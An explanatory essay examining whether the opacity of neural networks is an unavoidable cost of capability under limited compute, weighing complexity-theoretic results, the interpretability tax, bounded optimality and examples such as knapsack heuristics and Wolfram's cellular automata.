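# Is Opacity a Necessary Price of Capability under Limited Compute?

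## What it would mean for opacity to be the price of ability

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when people cannot follow or predict how it gets from input to output, even with full access to its code and internal numbers. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s, including the large language models behind chatbots, are opaque. Engineers can copy such a model, run it as often as they like and inspect every number in it, but they still cannot explain in any detail why it gave a particular answer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written about the problems this causes. Some assessments legally require an explanation that an opaque system cannot supply, and AI predictions about DNA and proteins often give biologists little insight.

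Whether people could avoid those problems depends on where the opacity comes from. It may be a by-product of current methods and hardware, or the ability itself may require it. The argument that ability requires opacity starts from the limited compute of real machines, which can do only so much calculation, at a limited speed and with limited memory.

A machine without such limits could act well using methods short enough to fit on a page. To play a board game perfectly, it would list every possible continuation to the end of the game, score the final positions, and work backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Any laptop can do this for tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. The same page of code would play Go perfectly, given enough time. But a Go game of 800 moves with 100 options at each can be played in 10^1600 ways, and a machine that played through a billion billion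 of them every second would need about 10^1582 seconds, compared with the universe's age of roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds.

Real machines therefore rely on heuristics, shortcuts that usually give a good answer with far less computation than an exact method but don't guarantee the best one. The strongest known heuristics for playing Go, recognising images and handling language are encoded in neural networks.

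A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer. The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples, and nobody chooses the final weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Students learn to understand those lines, but the trained network has millions of weights and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are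 So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to growing tomatoes, which a gardener can do by watering and weeding without knowing how the plant works.

### The argument in three steps

The claim that opacity is the price of ability breaks down into three steps:

1. Flexible ability under limited compute needs heuristics.
2. The best heuristics must be learned; people cannot write them by hand.
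3. Learned heuristics of that quality must be unreadable.

Few people dispute that a flexible machine needs heuristics. Adding numbers and sorting lists have exact methods that take little compute, so a machine that did nothing else would not need heuristics. They become necessary for tasks like Go, where the exact method would take an infeasible amount of compute, and for open-ended tasks like conversation, which have no known exact method.

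The evidence that learning is necessary comes mostly from failed attempts to do without it. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, and Lillicrap and Kording judge that they have largely not succeeded. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. These failures are decent inductive evidence about what human programmers can do, but they leave open whether explicit rules exist that no human has found, and whether a machine could find them and write them down.

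Most of the controversy is about unreadability, which learning alone does not produce. A learned decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can fit on an index card. The argument needs a reason why the *best* learned heuristics cannot be that short, and Lillicrap and Kording offer one. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but in Go the useful rules have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of them, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better. A short rulebook would therefore always lose to a long one.

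Limited compute is only one of the things that make learned systems large. The rules of Go fit on a page, so whatever a Go network stores beyond them substitutes for calculation that no machine can carry out. But learned systems also store knowledge of the world. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Even unlimited compute could not derive these facts from a short program. They have to come from outside, and a system that uses them has to store them somewhere. A large store of knowledge need not be opaque, however, since anyone can look up an entry in an enormous encyclopaedia and check it. For the third step to hold, learned knowledge must also resist being split into entries that a person could look up.

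### Which resource runs short

"Limited compute" can mean limits on several different resources, and making a system readable can require more of one without requiring more of the others. A developer uses training computation once, to find the weights, while the finished system uses computation each time it produces an answer. Serial steps must happen one after another, so adding processors that work in parallel does not speed them up. Memory limits how much a system can store, and width limits how many numbers one layer of a network can hold at once.

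Decision trees show why limits on training compute should be considered separately from limits on compute per answer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared ordinary trees with those from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for much smaller ones. The smaller trees were easier to read, but finding them took up to 100 times as much computing time. Once found, a smaller tree should, if anything, take less compute to run.

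Learning theory provides a sharper example. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) describes a learner that sees examples with *n* yes-or-no features and must find the rule behind their labels. The true rule has the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule, but no algorithm can reliably find one in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. Learning becomes feasible if the learner can instead answer with a list of clauses of the form "u or v or w", all of which must hold. Every "A or B or C" rule can be translated exactly into such a list. With 100 features, however, the learner has to consider (2 × 100)^3, or 8 million, possible clauses, and the list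 it produces may be far too long for a person to follow.

In this example, the short rule and the long list can compute the same function, so opacity adds nothing to what the finished system can do. Opacity makes the search faster but requires more data. The number of examples guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to *n* for the short form and to *n*^3 for the long one. The hardness result shows that a readable system can exist and match the opaque one exactly, yet be infeasible to find. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that learners meet this obstacle on ordinary problems.

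Width may matter because a network with fewer units than concepts has to store the concepts as overlapping patterns of activity, which researchers call superposition. One unit then responds to several unrelated things. The forum post *Interpretability isn't Free* argues that adding units would not solve this, because there are always further refinements of concepts to store. Each refinement lowers the error only slightly, but the reductions add up over thousands or millions of concepts.

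Human inspectors also have limits, which better chips do not remove. A person who looked at one weight per second without stopping would need about 2,200 years to inspect a network with 70 billion weights. AI Frontiers reports that researchers at Google DeepMind needed months of intensive work to find a group of units involved in one specific task in Chinchilla, a model of that size, and that the units did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines opacity by whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps behind it in time. By that definition, an explanation that reaches a loan officer a year after the application comes too late.

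### Unread, too costly to read, or without a short account

People can fail to understand a system for several reasons, some of them unrelated to compute. In a 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three: secrecy by companies and states, the public's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how learning algorithms work at scale and how people reason. Only the mismatch is relevant here, since the question assumes trained inspectors with full access.

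*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition of epistemic opacity that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing whether and why the result holds. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, which involve far more calculations than any group of people could check.

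This definition is too broad for the present question. Exhaustive search through a billion positions is essentially opaque by Humphreys's standard, because nobody can survey the steps. Yet anyone who has read the page of code can say that the program picked its move because no other move guaranteed a better result. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. A scientist can know all the elements if they are large chunks of the calculation, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By this definition, exhaustive search is fairly transparent and a trained network is not, which is the contrast the three-step argument depends on.

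Difficulty can have different causes, though, and "nobody understands this network" can mean any of the following:

- Nobody has read it yet. The network is new, or few people have tried. This is a fact about effort so far and implies nothing about necessity.
- Reading it costs too much. An account exists that a person could follow, but finding it would take more labour or compute than anyone will pay for. Better tools can change this.
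- No short account of it exists. Any description that captures what the network does is too long for a person to take in, whatever tools produced it.

Only the last would make opacity permanent for a given system, and it is also the hardest to establish. AI Frontiers argues for it from file sizes. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so a paragraph of less than a kilobyte seems unlikely to capture the model's behaviour. If one could, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. This argument is persuasive against a one-paragraph explanation, but much weaker against a well-organised thousand-page account that a team could divide up. The same commentary reports that Amodei expects an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, so he evidently thinks that cost is the obstacle and that it will fall.

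Shortness would not be enough to make a network understandable anyway. Many computer scientists accept the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that understanding is compression, but *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points to a puzzle in it: Kepler's laws compress the motions of the planets and help us understand them, whereas a stenographer's shorthand compresses a record and explains nothing. Similarly, Lillicrap and Kording note that engineers can shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the small versions are no easier to understand.

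### How strong the claim is

People who say that ability requires opacity may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that no readable system could match an opaque one, however many resources its developer used. A weaker claim is that a readable system can match an opaque one but always needs more resources to do so. The weakest is that it needs more resources with today's methods. The title of *Interpretability isn't Free* suggests a universal claim, but a footnote limits the claim to the current way of building language models.

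The word "always" is hard to defend even on paper. Dziugaite and colleagues treat readability as a constraint: the learner may choose only from a set of readable models, H_I, which is part of a larger set H. The expected error of a trained model on new cases is then a sum,

error = (lowest error any model in the set can reach) + (shortfall from learning on a finite sample).

Shrinking the set from H to H_I can never improve the first term, because every readable model was already available in H. It can improve the second, because a learner with fewer options is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. Requiring readability therefore lowers accuracy if the first effect is larger, leaves it unchanged if the two are equal, and raises it if the second is larger. The gain is most likely when data are scarce. With abundant data, the second term is small for both sets, so the result depends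 mainly on how good the best readable model is. A finding from a few hundred hospital records may thus be weak evidence about a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

### The interpretability tax

The interpretability tax is the extra compute, or the lost performance, that results from requiring a system to be readable. Measured in compute, it is the amount a readable system needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the amount an opaque system needs to reach the same level. A tax of 1 means that readability requires no extra compute. If no readable system can reach that level, the tax is infinite.

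The size of the number matters at least as much as whether it exceeds 1. Suppose a developer has $100 million for training and the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Tax of 1.2 | Tax of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a readable system that equals a $100 million opaque one | $120 million | $50 billion |
| Cost of the opaque system that a $100 million readable one equals | $83 million | $200,000 |
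| Wait until $100 million buys the readable equal of today's $100 million opaque system | about 6 months | about 18 years |

The claim that readable systems need more compute is true whether the tax is small or very large, but the consequences differ. With a tax of 1.2, a developer who insists on readability falls half a year behind. Customers might accept that delay, and a regulator could ask for it. With a tax of 500, the developer's readable system would be only about as capable as a black box (a model whose users can't follow how it reaches its outputs) that a small start-up could train. Any rival willing to ignore readability would win easily.

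A single ratio also can't fully describe how much extra compute transparency requires. Extra compute for training is spent once, whereas extra compute for answering is spent every time someone uses the system, so the same ratio can be trivial for a research model and prohibitive for a service with a billion users. The ratio can also differ between tasks, and it can rise or fall as systems become more capable. A ratio of 1.2 for small models is poor evidence about large ones unless someone has measured the trend.

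Expectations about the tax differ widely. In Scallan's (2026) interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says the trade-off between accuracy and readability is mostly a myth. Stephen Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that opacity is unavoidable, because a learning system that people can understand cannot use the full power of computation. In the comments on the forum post *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, one participant suggests that the tax, as a share of total resources, might stay above zero for a very long time. Another expects readability and capability to support each other, since sparse networks, in which most connections are absent, are faster to run and easier to check.

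## Proofs that strong predictors and full explanations must be long

A few theorems prove that a predictor of a given power, or a complete explanation of a given system, must contain at least a certain number of bits, however cleverly someone writes it. They look like proof that the best learned heuristics cannot be readable, which would settle the question, but they establish only a minimum length. Stating that minimum requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on the writer's skill.

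The standard measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The text "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code can print it, so its complexity is at most a few hundred bits. A record of two million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, is just as long, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

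Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, which hardly matters for complex objects. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can look up the value for a particular neural network. The measure also ignores running time, so a program can count as short even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

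### A sequence that defeats its predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method that quickly learns to predict any sequence a computer can generate. The method is short to state, but no computer can run it, even with unlimited time. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) asks whether a method that computers can run could be nearly as general and still simple.

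In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. Legg allows it unlimited compute and data. Some very complex sequences are easy to learn by this standard. For example, a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it, because it makes no mistakes after the coin tosses end.

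Every predictor nevertheless fails completely on some sequence. We can build that sequence one bit at a time, making each bit the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, if the predictor guesses 0 at first and after that always guesses a repeat of the last bit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every guess is wrong. Random guessing doesn't help, because we can always pick whichever bit the predictor rates as less likely.

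This contrary sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that prints it needs only a copy of the predictor and a fixed instruction, *c* bits long, to flip each guess. Now suppose that a predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It does not learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity,

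*n* < K(contrary sequence) ≤ K(*p*) + *c*,

and therefore K(*p*) > *n* − *c*. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

Legg adds a claim modelled on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. When *n* is above some threshold *m*, no proof can show that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, although such programs exist. Suppose such proofs existed for some large *n*. A small program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that a predictor learns all these sequences, and print that predictor. The program contains little besides the axioms and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor,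 which is impossible because any such predictor has no description shorter than about *n* bits.

For reasonable choices of axioms, Legg puts *m* at around 1,000 bits, or roughly 125 characters of plain text. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the theorem only rules out proving a guarantee that covers every sequence up to the limit. People can still prove narrower guarantees and understand how a predictor works.

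How much this matters for real machines depends on which sequences require a long predictor. Legg shows that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. Given *n* bits, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each, discards those whose output disagrees with the bits so far, and predicts the next bit of the first remaining program's output. Only sequences that are slower to compute than this can require a long predictor. For the hundredth bit, 2^100 steps would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second. So if compute is unlimited, the theorem requires a predictor to be complex only when it must learn sequences that nobody could ever generate.

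Limits on compute change this. Legg points out that the proof also works for measures of complexity that count time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. Suppose that programs of up to *n* bits generate the sequences at one bit per second, and that the predictor must answer in just under a second. A program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction is then also fast enough to generate one of these sequences, so the predictor again needs about *n* bits. With exponentially more time, a small predictor could try all the programs. Extra length therefore replaces computation here, as assumed in the argument for opacity. The result still applies only to a predictor that must handle *every* such sequence, including one built to defeat it. A predictor that needs to handle only the sequences that occur in the world may be shorter.

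### Explanations simpler than the system

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the same measure to explanations. Rao defines an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function *g* that approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to follow. The paper's Complexity Gap Theorem holds that if *g* is simpler than *f* by more than a constant, *f* and *g* must differ on at least one input.

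The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, they would be the same function. The short program for *g* would then also compute *f*, so *f* would be no more complex than *g*, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is easy to prove, and its consequences are limited. It guarantees only that an explanation that is too short will differ from the network on at least one input, which may never come up. It also concerns the complexity of what the network does, which may be far below the size of its file. For example, if a network with a billion weights has learned only to add two numbers, a very short program explains its behaviour perfectly. The theorem rules out short, perfect explanations only for systems whose behaviour has no short program. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so nobody can prove by calculation that a given chatbot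 is one of these systems.

Rao also estimates how fast explanations grow for smooth functions, whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. One way to describe such a function is to divide the input space into small cubes and list one output value per cube. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Then 64 cubes are enough for two inputs, but ten inputs take 16^10 cubes, or about a trillion. The length of the description grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

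This is only an upper bound, a length that always suffices. The minimum length that Rao derives grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, and for ten inputs it is a few dozen bits, ignoring constants. Rao concludes from the two bounds that the exponential growth is intrinsic, but the gap between them is enormous. Some smooth functions do need exponentially long descriptions, because there are far more distinguishable smooth functions than short programs, but others have short descriptions. The average of the inputs, for example, is a smooth function that can be described in one line whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand. Rao also shows that the exponent depends on how many independent directions the data vary in. If a system takes 1,000 input numbers but real cases lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10.

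Local explanations, which need to hold only near one input, can be much shorter. Rao's bound for them grows with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size divided by the permitted error. The proof is sound when the neighbourhood is so small that a single constant is accurate enough. Suppose a credit score can change by at most one point for every $100 of income, and an error of five points is acceptable. Then "the score is 640" is a valid local explanation for all incomes within $500 of the applicant's. It is short because it contains so little information, and it doesn't show the applicant why the score is 640. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's program must return a different constant for each of many small regions, and the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store them.

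Rao concludes from these results that regulators face a trilemma, because they cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error all at once. The proof does not fully support the word "negligible", because it measures error by the single worst input. An explanation that is badly wrong in one case out of 10^100 fails by that measure, but a regulator who cares about the average error, or about the cases that banks and hospitals see, could accept it.

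### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the system performs. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The system works in a complex environment, where the right answers have no short programs.
- It performs well.
- Its explanation is short, which they treat as necessary for people to understand it.
- Its explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could calculate from it the exact probability of every output.

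They measure performance by log-perplexity, the number of bits of surprise in the correct answer. A system that gave the correct answer a probability of 1/8 has a log-perplexity of 3 bits, and one that was certain of it has 0. The conditional complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the question. Averaged over questions and answers,

log-perplexity + length of explanation ≥ conditional complexity of the answer − small terms,

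with all quantities in bits. The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof uses the explanation to compress answers. Because the explanation is completely faithful, anyone can use it to calculate how probable each answer is and build a code that gives probable answers short codewords. The correct answer's codeword then takes about as many bits as the answer's log-perplexity. The explanation and codeword together form a program that prints the answer, so their combined length cannot be less than the answer's conditional complexity.

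The inequality is correct, but the explanations it requires are much shorter than the paper's conclusions suggest. Suppose a chatbot writes one-page answers of 3,000 characters, which take 21,000 bits at 7 bits per character. The conditional complexity of a page cannot be much higher than that, because a program can always print the page by quoting it. So even if the chatbot assigns probability 1 to every word, the bound never requires more than about one page of explanation for one page of answer. The explanation in the theorem covers the system's behaviour on a single question, and for a chatbot with no randomness, "it prints the following page", followed by the page itself, would satisfy the definition.

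The bound usually requires less than that. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and a good chatbot spreads its probability over them, so its surprise at any particular answer is considerable. Suppose that the shortest program for a page takes 4,000 bits, since English is highly compressible, and that the chatbot's log-perplexity is 3,500 bits. The explanation must then supply the remaining 500 bits, or about 70 characters. Suzuki and Wang note that the bound would not constrain explanations if it used entropy, the lowest average surprise any predictor could achieve, instead of complexity. To show that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, they use a world with one question whose only correct answer is a fixed, patternless string. A system that always gives this string has zero surprise, so its explanation must contain the string.

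In practice, fixed but arbitrary facts such as dates, names and telephone numbers are similar to that string. A defender of the theorem could therefore treat a million factual questions as a single input, so that one explanation must cover all the answers. If the system gives the correct answers with near certainty, the explanation must be about as long as the compressed facts. This bound is much stronger, and it is reasonable because a full explanation of a language model's answers has to include the information in them.

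Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. This conclusion depends on real environments being complex in their sense. They concede that there is little hope of calculating that complexity, and they offer the claim that it is high as a hypothesis, supported by the long failure of smaller programs to write good text. They also leave limits on computing time to future work, although the argument for opacity starts from those limits.

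### Long and readable, short and baffling

All three works treat length as an obstacle to understanding, and very great length is one. Suzuki and Wang note that the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits, while even a small language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits.

A telephone directory with a million entries would take nearly three weeks to read day and night, and no short program can reproduce it, since most of the numbers follow no pattern. It is still readable, like an encyclopaedia, and people can use it because it is in alphabetical order and each entry stands alone. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might be easy to follow if it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular explanation would have a short equivalent, which their theorem rules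 out. This reply deals with repetition but not with the directory, which has no short equivalent.

Short programs can be baffling. One such program halves a whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until the result is 1. This takes 10 steps starting from 26, but 111 steps starting from 27, with values as high as 9,232 along the way. Nothing in the rule would lead a reader to expect this. Wolfram bases his case for opacity on simple programs with unpredictable behaviour.

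Trained networks can also have short but unhelpful descriptions. For a Go network that learned only by playing against itself, the rules of Go, the learning code and the random seed fit on a few pages, and anyone who ran them again with the same arithmetic would get exactly the same weights. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most a few pages, even if its weights fill a large disk. Under Rao's definition of complexity and Suzuki and Wang's definition of a faithful explanation, those pages are a short and complete explanation of the network, but they don't help anyone see why it plays a particular move. A more useful explanation would have to save the reader the work of repeating the computation, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how much work an explanation saves.

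Legg describes a predictor that is about as complex as his theorem requires but easy to understand. To learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side. No general method can tell a program that is stuck from one that is slow, so the predictor also contains the number *h* of programs that never stop producing output. It waits until *h* programs have produced enough bits, finds one whose output matches the sequence so far, and copies its next bit. After enough bits, only programs that generate the sequence can still match. Nearly all of the predictor's complexity lies in *h*, which has at most 302 digits for *n* = 1,000. The meaning of *h* is clear even though nobody can calculate it, so this kind of complexity makes a predictor impossible to find without making it hard to understand.

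A measure closer to readability would also have to count the reader's effort. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes one with two parts: the amount of description needed to show how a model's components fit together, which depends only on the model, and the effort needed to interpret what each component means, which depends on the reader. A directory scores high on the first part and almost zero on the second. For a neural network, the second part may be larger, and no theorem about Kolmogorov complexity puts a lower limit on it.

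### Would full rules make a language model an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues from capability to opacity without measuring length. If someone could fully explain a large language model (LLM), the explanation would be a set of human-readable rules describing what the model does on every input. A computer that followed those rules would be an expert system, the dominant kind of AI program in the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are far weaker than LLMs. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the capabilities LLMs have beyond expert systems are exactly the ones rules cannot capture. Cheng presents this as a stronger claim than Rao's trade-off because it equates the valuable part of a model with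 the unexplainable part.

Cheng uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng equates a full explanation with an expert system, the term covers any set of readable rules, whatever their source. But the evidence that expert systems are weak comes only from those that people built, which were limited to what specialists could put into words and a team could type in. Rules extracted from a trained model could number in the millions and include regularities that no specialist had noticed. The same reasoning would also imply that no computer program can translate as well as a neural network, because for decades hand-written translation programs were far worse than today's networks. That conclusion is false, since a trained network is itself a computer program.

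Cheng gives another reason to think the obstacle is one of principle. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, a cook named Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle he used before. Cheng holds that no number of discrete rules can capture variables that continuously depend on one another. But people often describe such systems with equations. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, states in one line how each planet's motion depends on the positions of all the others. Cheng counts formulas among the discrete tools that can only approximate a continuous reality. That may be true of oxen and planets, but a language model runs on digital hardware, where every weight and intermediate result is a number with finitely many digits.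 The model's code and weights are therefore already an exact discrete description of it.

Even if the proof by contradiction worked, it would show only that some of a model's abilities can't be written as a readable set of rules, not which ones or how many. Extraction, unlike an interview, starts with a system that already has the ability and lets researchers change any part of it and observe the effect. Researchers have recovered explicit algorithms from a few small networks this way.

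## Arguments from limited computing time

Results about running time are more directly relevant to the argument for opacity than theorems about length are. Some explain why machines need heuristics, and others measure how much computation it takes to explain an existing system.

### Why exact methods run out of time

Suppose a medical program tracks 100 diseases and symptoms, each present or absent. They can combine in 2^100 (about 10^30) ways, so no computer could store a probability for every combination. A Bayesian network avoids this by recording only which items directly influence which others. If each item depends directly on at most three others, 800 numbers are enough.

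A compact description does not make the answers quick to calculate, though. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for all such networks, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as timetabling and large Sudokus. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

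The proof turns logical puzzles into Bayesian networks. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a fair coin flip, further variables record whether each condition holds, and a final variable is true only if they all do. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the final variable has a nonzero probability of being true, so anyone who can calculate that probability can tell whether a solution exists. This is a worst-case result, and exact inference is quick when the links in a network form no loops.

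As in Go, the number of possible plans grows too quickly with each step for exhaustive search. With 10 possible actions at each step, a machine a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time. There are exceptions here too. An exact algorithm can find the shortest driving route across a city in moments, despite the astronomical number of possible routes, because it needs to keep only the best way to reach each junction.

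### The best program for a given machine

If no machine can always find the best action, designers need another standard. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), reject the usual one, under which a program is rational if it would eventually reach the right choice. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10^50 times too long over a move. They propose *bounded optimality*, which compares whole programs instead of single actions. For a machine *M* and a set of environments *E*, the bounded-optimal program is

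*l*_opt = the program *l* in *L_M* with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *L_M* contains every program that *M* can run and *V* is the average score that a program earns on that machine, delays included. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs, though their number has about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules.

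The best program depends on the time available as well as the task. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine must act after exactly 8 seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and a machine with no answer ready scores zero, the 5-second procedure does better. It has a 50% chance of finishing in time and scores 0.25 on average, while the 7-second procedure has a 30% chance and scores 0.21.

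Readability plays no part in this definition. Russell and Subramanian describe each procedure only by its running time and quality, and they agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". A designer who considers only readable programs cannot beat the best program overall, just as shrinking a set of models cannot improve its best member. But the definition doesn't determine whether this restriction reduces quality, or by how much.

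### Work done in advance

A machine that lacks time to work out each answer can sometimes do the work beforehand and store the results, as chess programs do with tables of solved endgames. Suppose an exact method takes an hour per question, and 1,000 hours of preparation would cut that to a second. After about 1,000 questions, the preparation would have saved as much time as it took.

Researchers in *knowledge compilation* study this exchange of memory for time. They translate a logical formula into a form that may be much longer but allows quick answers. In 2002, Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis published a comparison of such forms, covering how compact each one is and which questions it can be used to answer quickly.

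The same rule can take far more space in one form than in another. Take the rule "the lamp is lit if an odd number of 30 switches are on". A table of all cases has 2^30 rows, or about a billion. A decision tree needs as many leaves, because no branch can end before testing every switch. But a *decision diagram*, a flowchart whose branches may rejoin, needs only 59 tests. After each switch, all that matters is whether the count so far is odd or even, so the branches merge into two. The diagram is as fast as the tree, and a person can follow it.

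Training a neural network can also be seen as work done in advance. But a compiler starts from an explicit formula and preserves its meaning exactly, so people can always go back to the formula, whereas training starts from examples, so there is usually no formula to go back to. The opacity therefore comes from using a search over weights that determines what is stored and in what form, not from storing work in advance, which tables and diagrams also do.

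### A heuristic that anyone can follow

Heuristics can also be explicit. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms, and the aim is to pack the most valuable selection from three items with weights and values of (6, 30), (5, 24) and (5, 24). Checking every selection always finds the best one, but 50 items allow 2^50 selections, about a million billion, and the general problem is NP-hard.

A greedy packer takes items in order of value per kilogram and skips any that no longer fit. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms, and the available items are one 6-kilogram item worth 30 and two 5-kilogram items worth 24 each. The packer takes the 6-kilogram item first because it is worth 5 per kilogram and the others are worth 4.8. Neither of the others fits in the remaining 4 kilograms, so the packed items are worth 30. The best choice is the two 5-kilogram items, which are worth 48 together.

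Greedy packing can do far worse than this. If a 100-kilogram bag could hold either a 1-kilogram item worth 2 or a 100-kilogram item worth 100, the packer would take the small one and end up with a value of 2. The packer can avoid this by comparing the greedy packing with the single most valuable item and keeping whichever is worth more. If each item fits in the bag by itself, the result is always worth at least half the optimum.

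The proof starts from the first item on the greedy list that doesn't fit. If the packer could cut that item and take just enough to fill the bag, no packing could be worth more, since every kilogram would hold the most valuable material available. The items already packed plus the whole of that item are therefore worth at least as much as the optimum, so either the packed items or that item must be worth at least half the optimum. In the first example they are worth 30 and 24, which add up to 54, more than the optimum of 48.

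This heuristic is fast, sometimes wrong and completely readable, and its guarantee holds for every possible set of items. So the need for shortcuts does not by itself produce opacity. But packing is a much simpler task than conversation, for which nobody has found a comparable rule.

### Computations that happen to work

Wolfram gives a reason why learned shortcuts, unlike greedy packing, would be unreadable. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no quicker way to find out what it does than to carry out every step. He thinks such processes are everywhere, even among very simple programs, and that learning selects whichever ones happen to give the right results.

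His evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one experiment, a grid of black and white cells fills up row by row. Each cell's colour depends on its neighbours in the row before, by one of two simple rules, and the choices of rule correspond to a network's weights. The goal was to produce a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A program randomly changed one rule choice at a time and kept each change unless it made the result worse. It easily found solutions, but most had no recognisable mechanism. A person can solve the problem by using the second rule at one well-chosen place, but the random search usually misses this solution.

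Wolfram also compared grids that compute small logical functions. Grids built by ordinary engineering methods were understandable but considerably larger than the smallest possible grids and those found by random search. He compares learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

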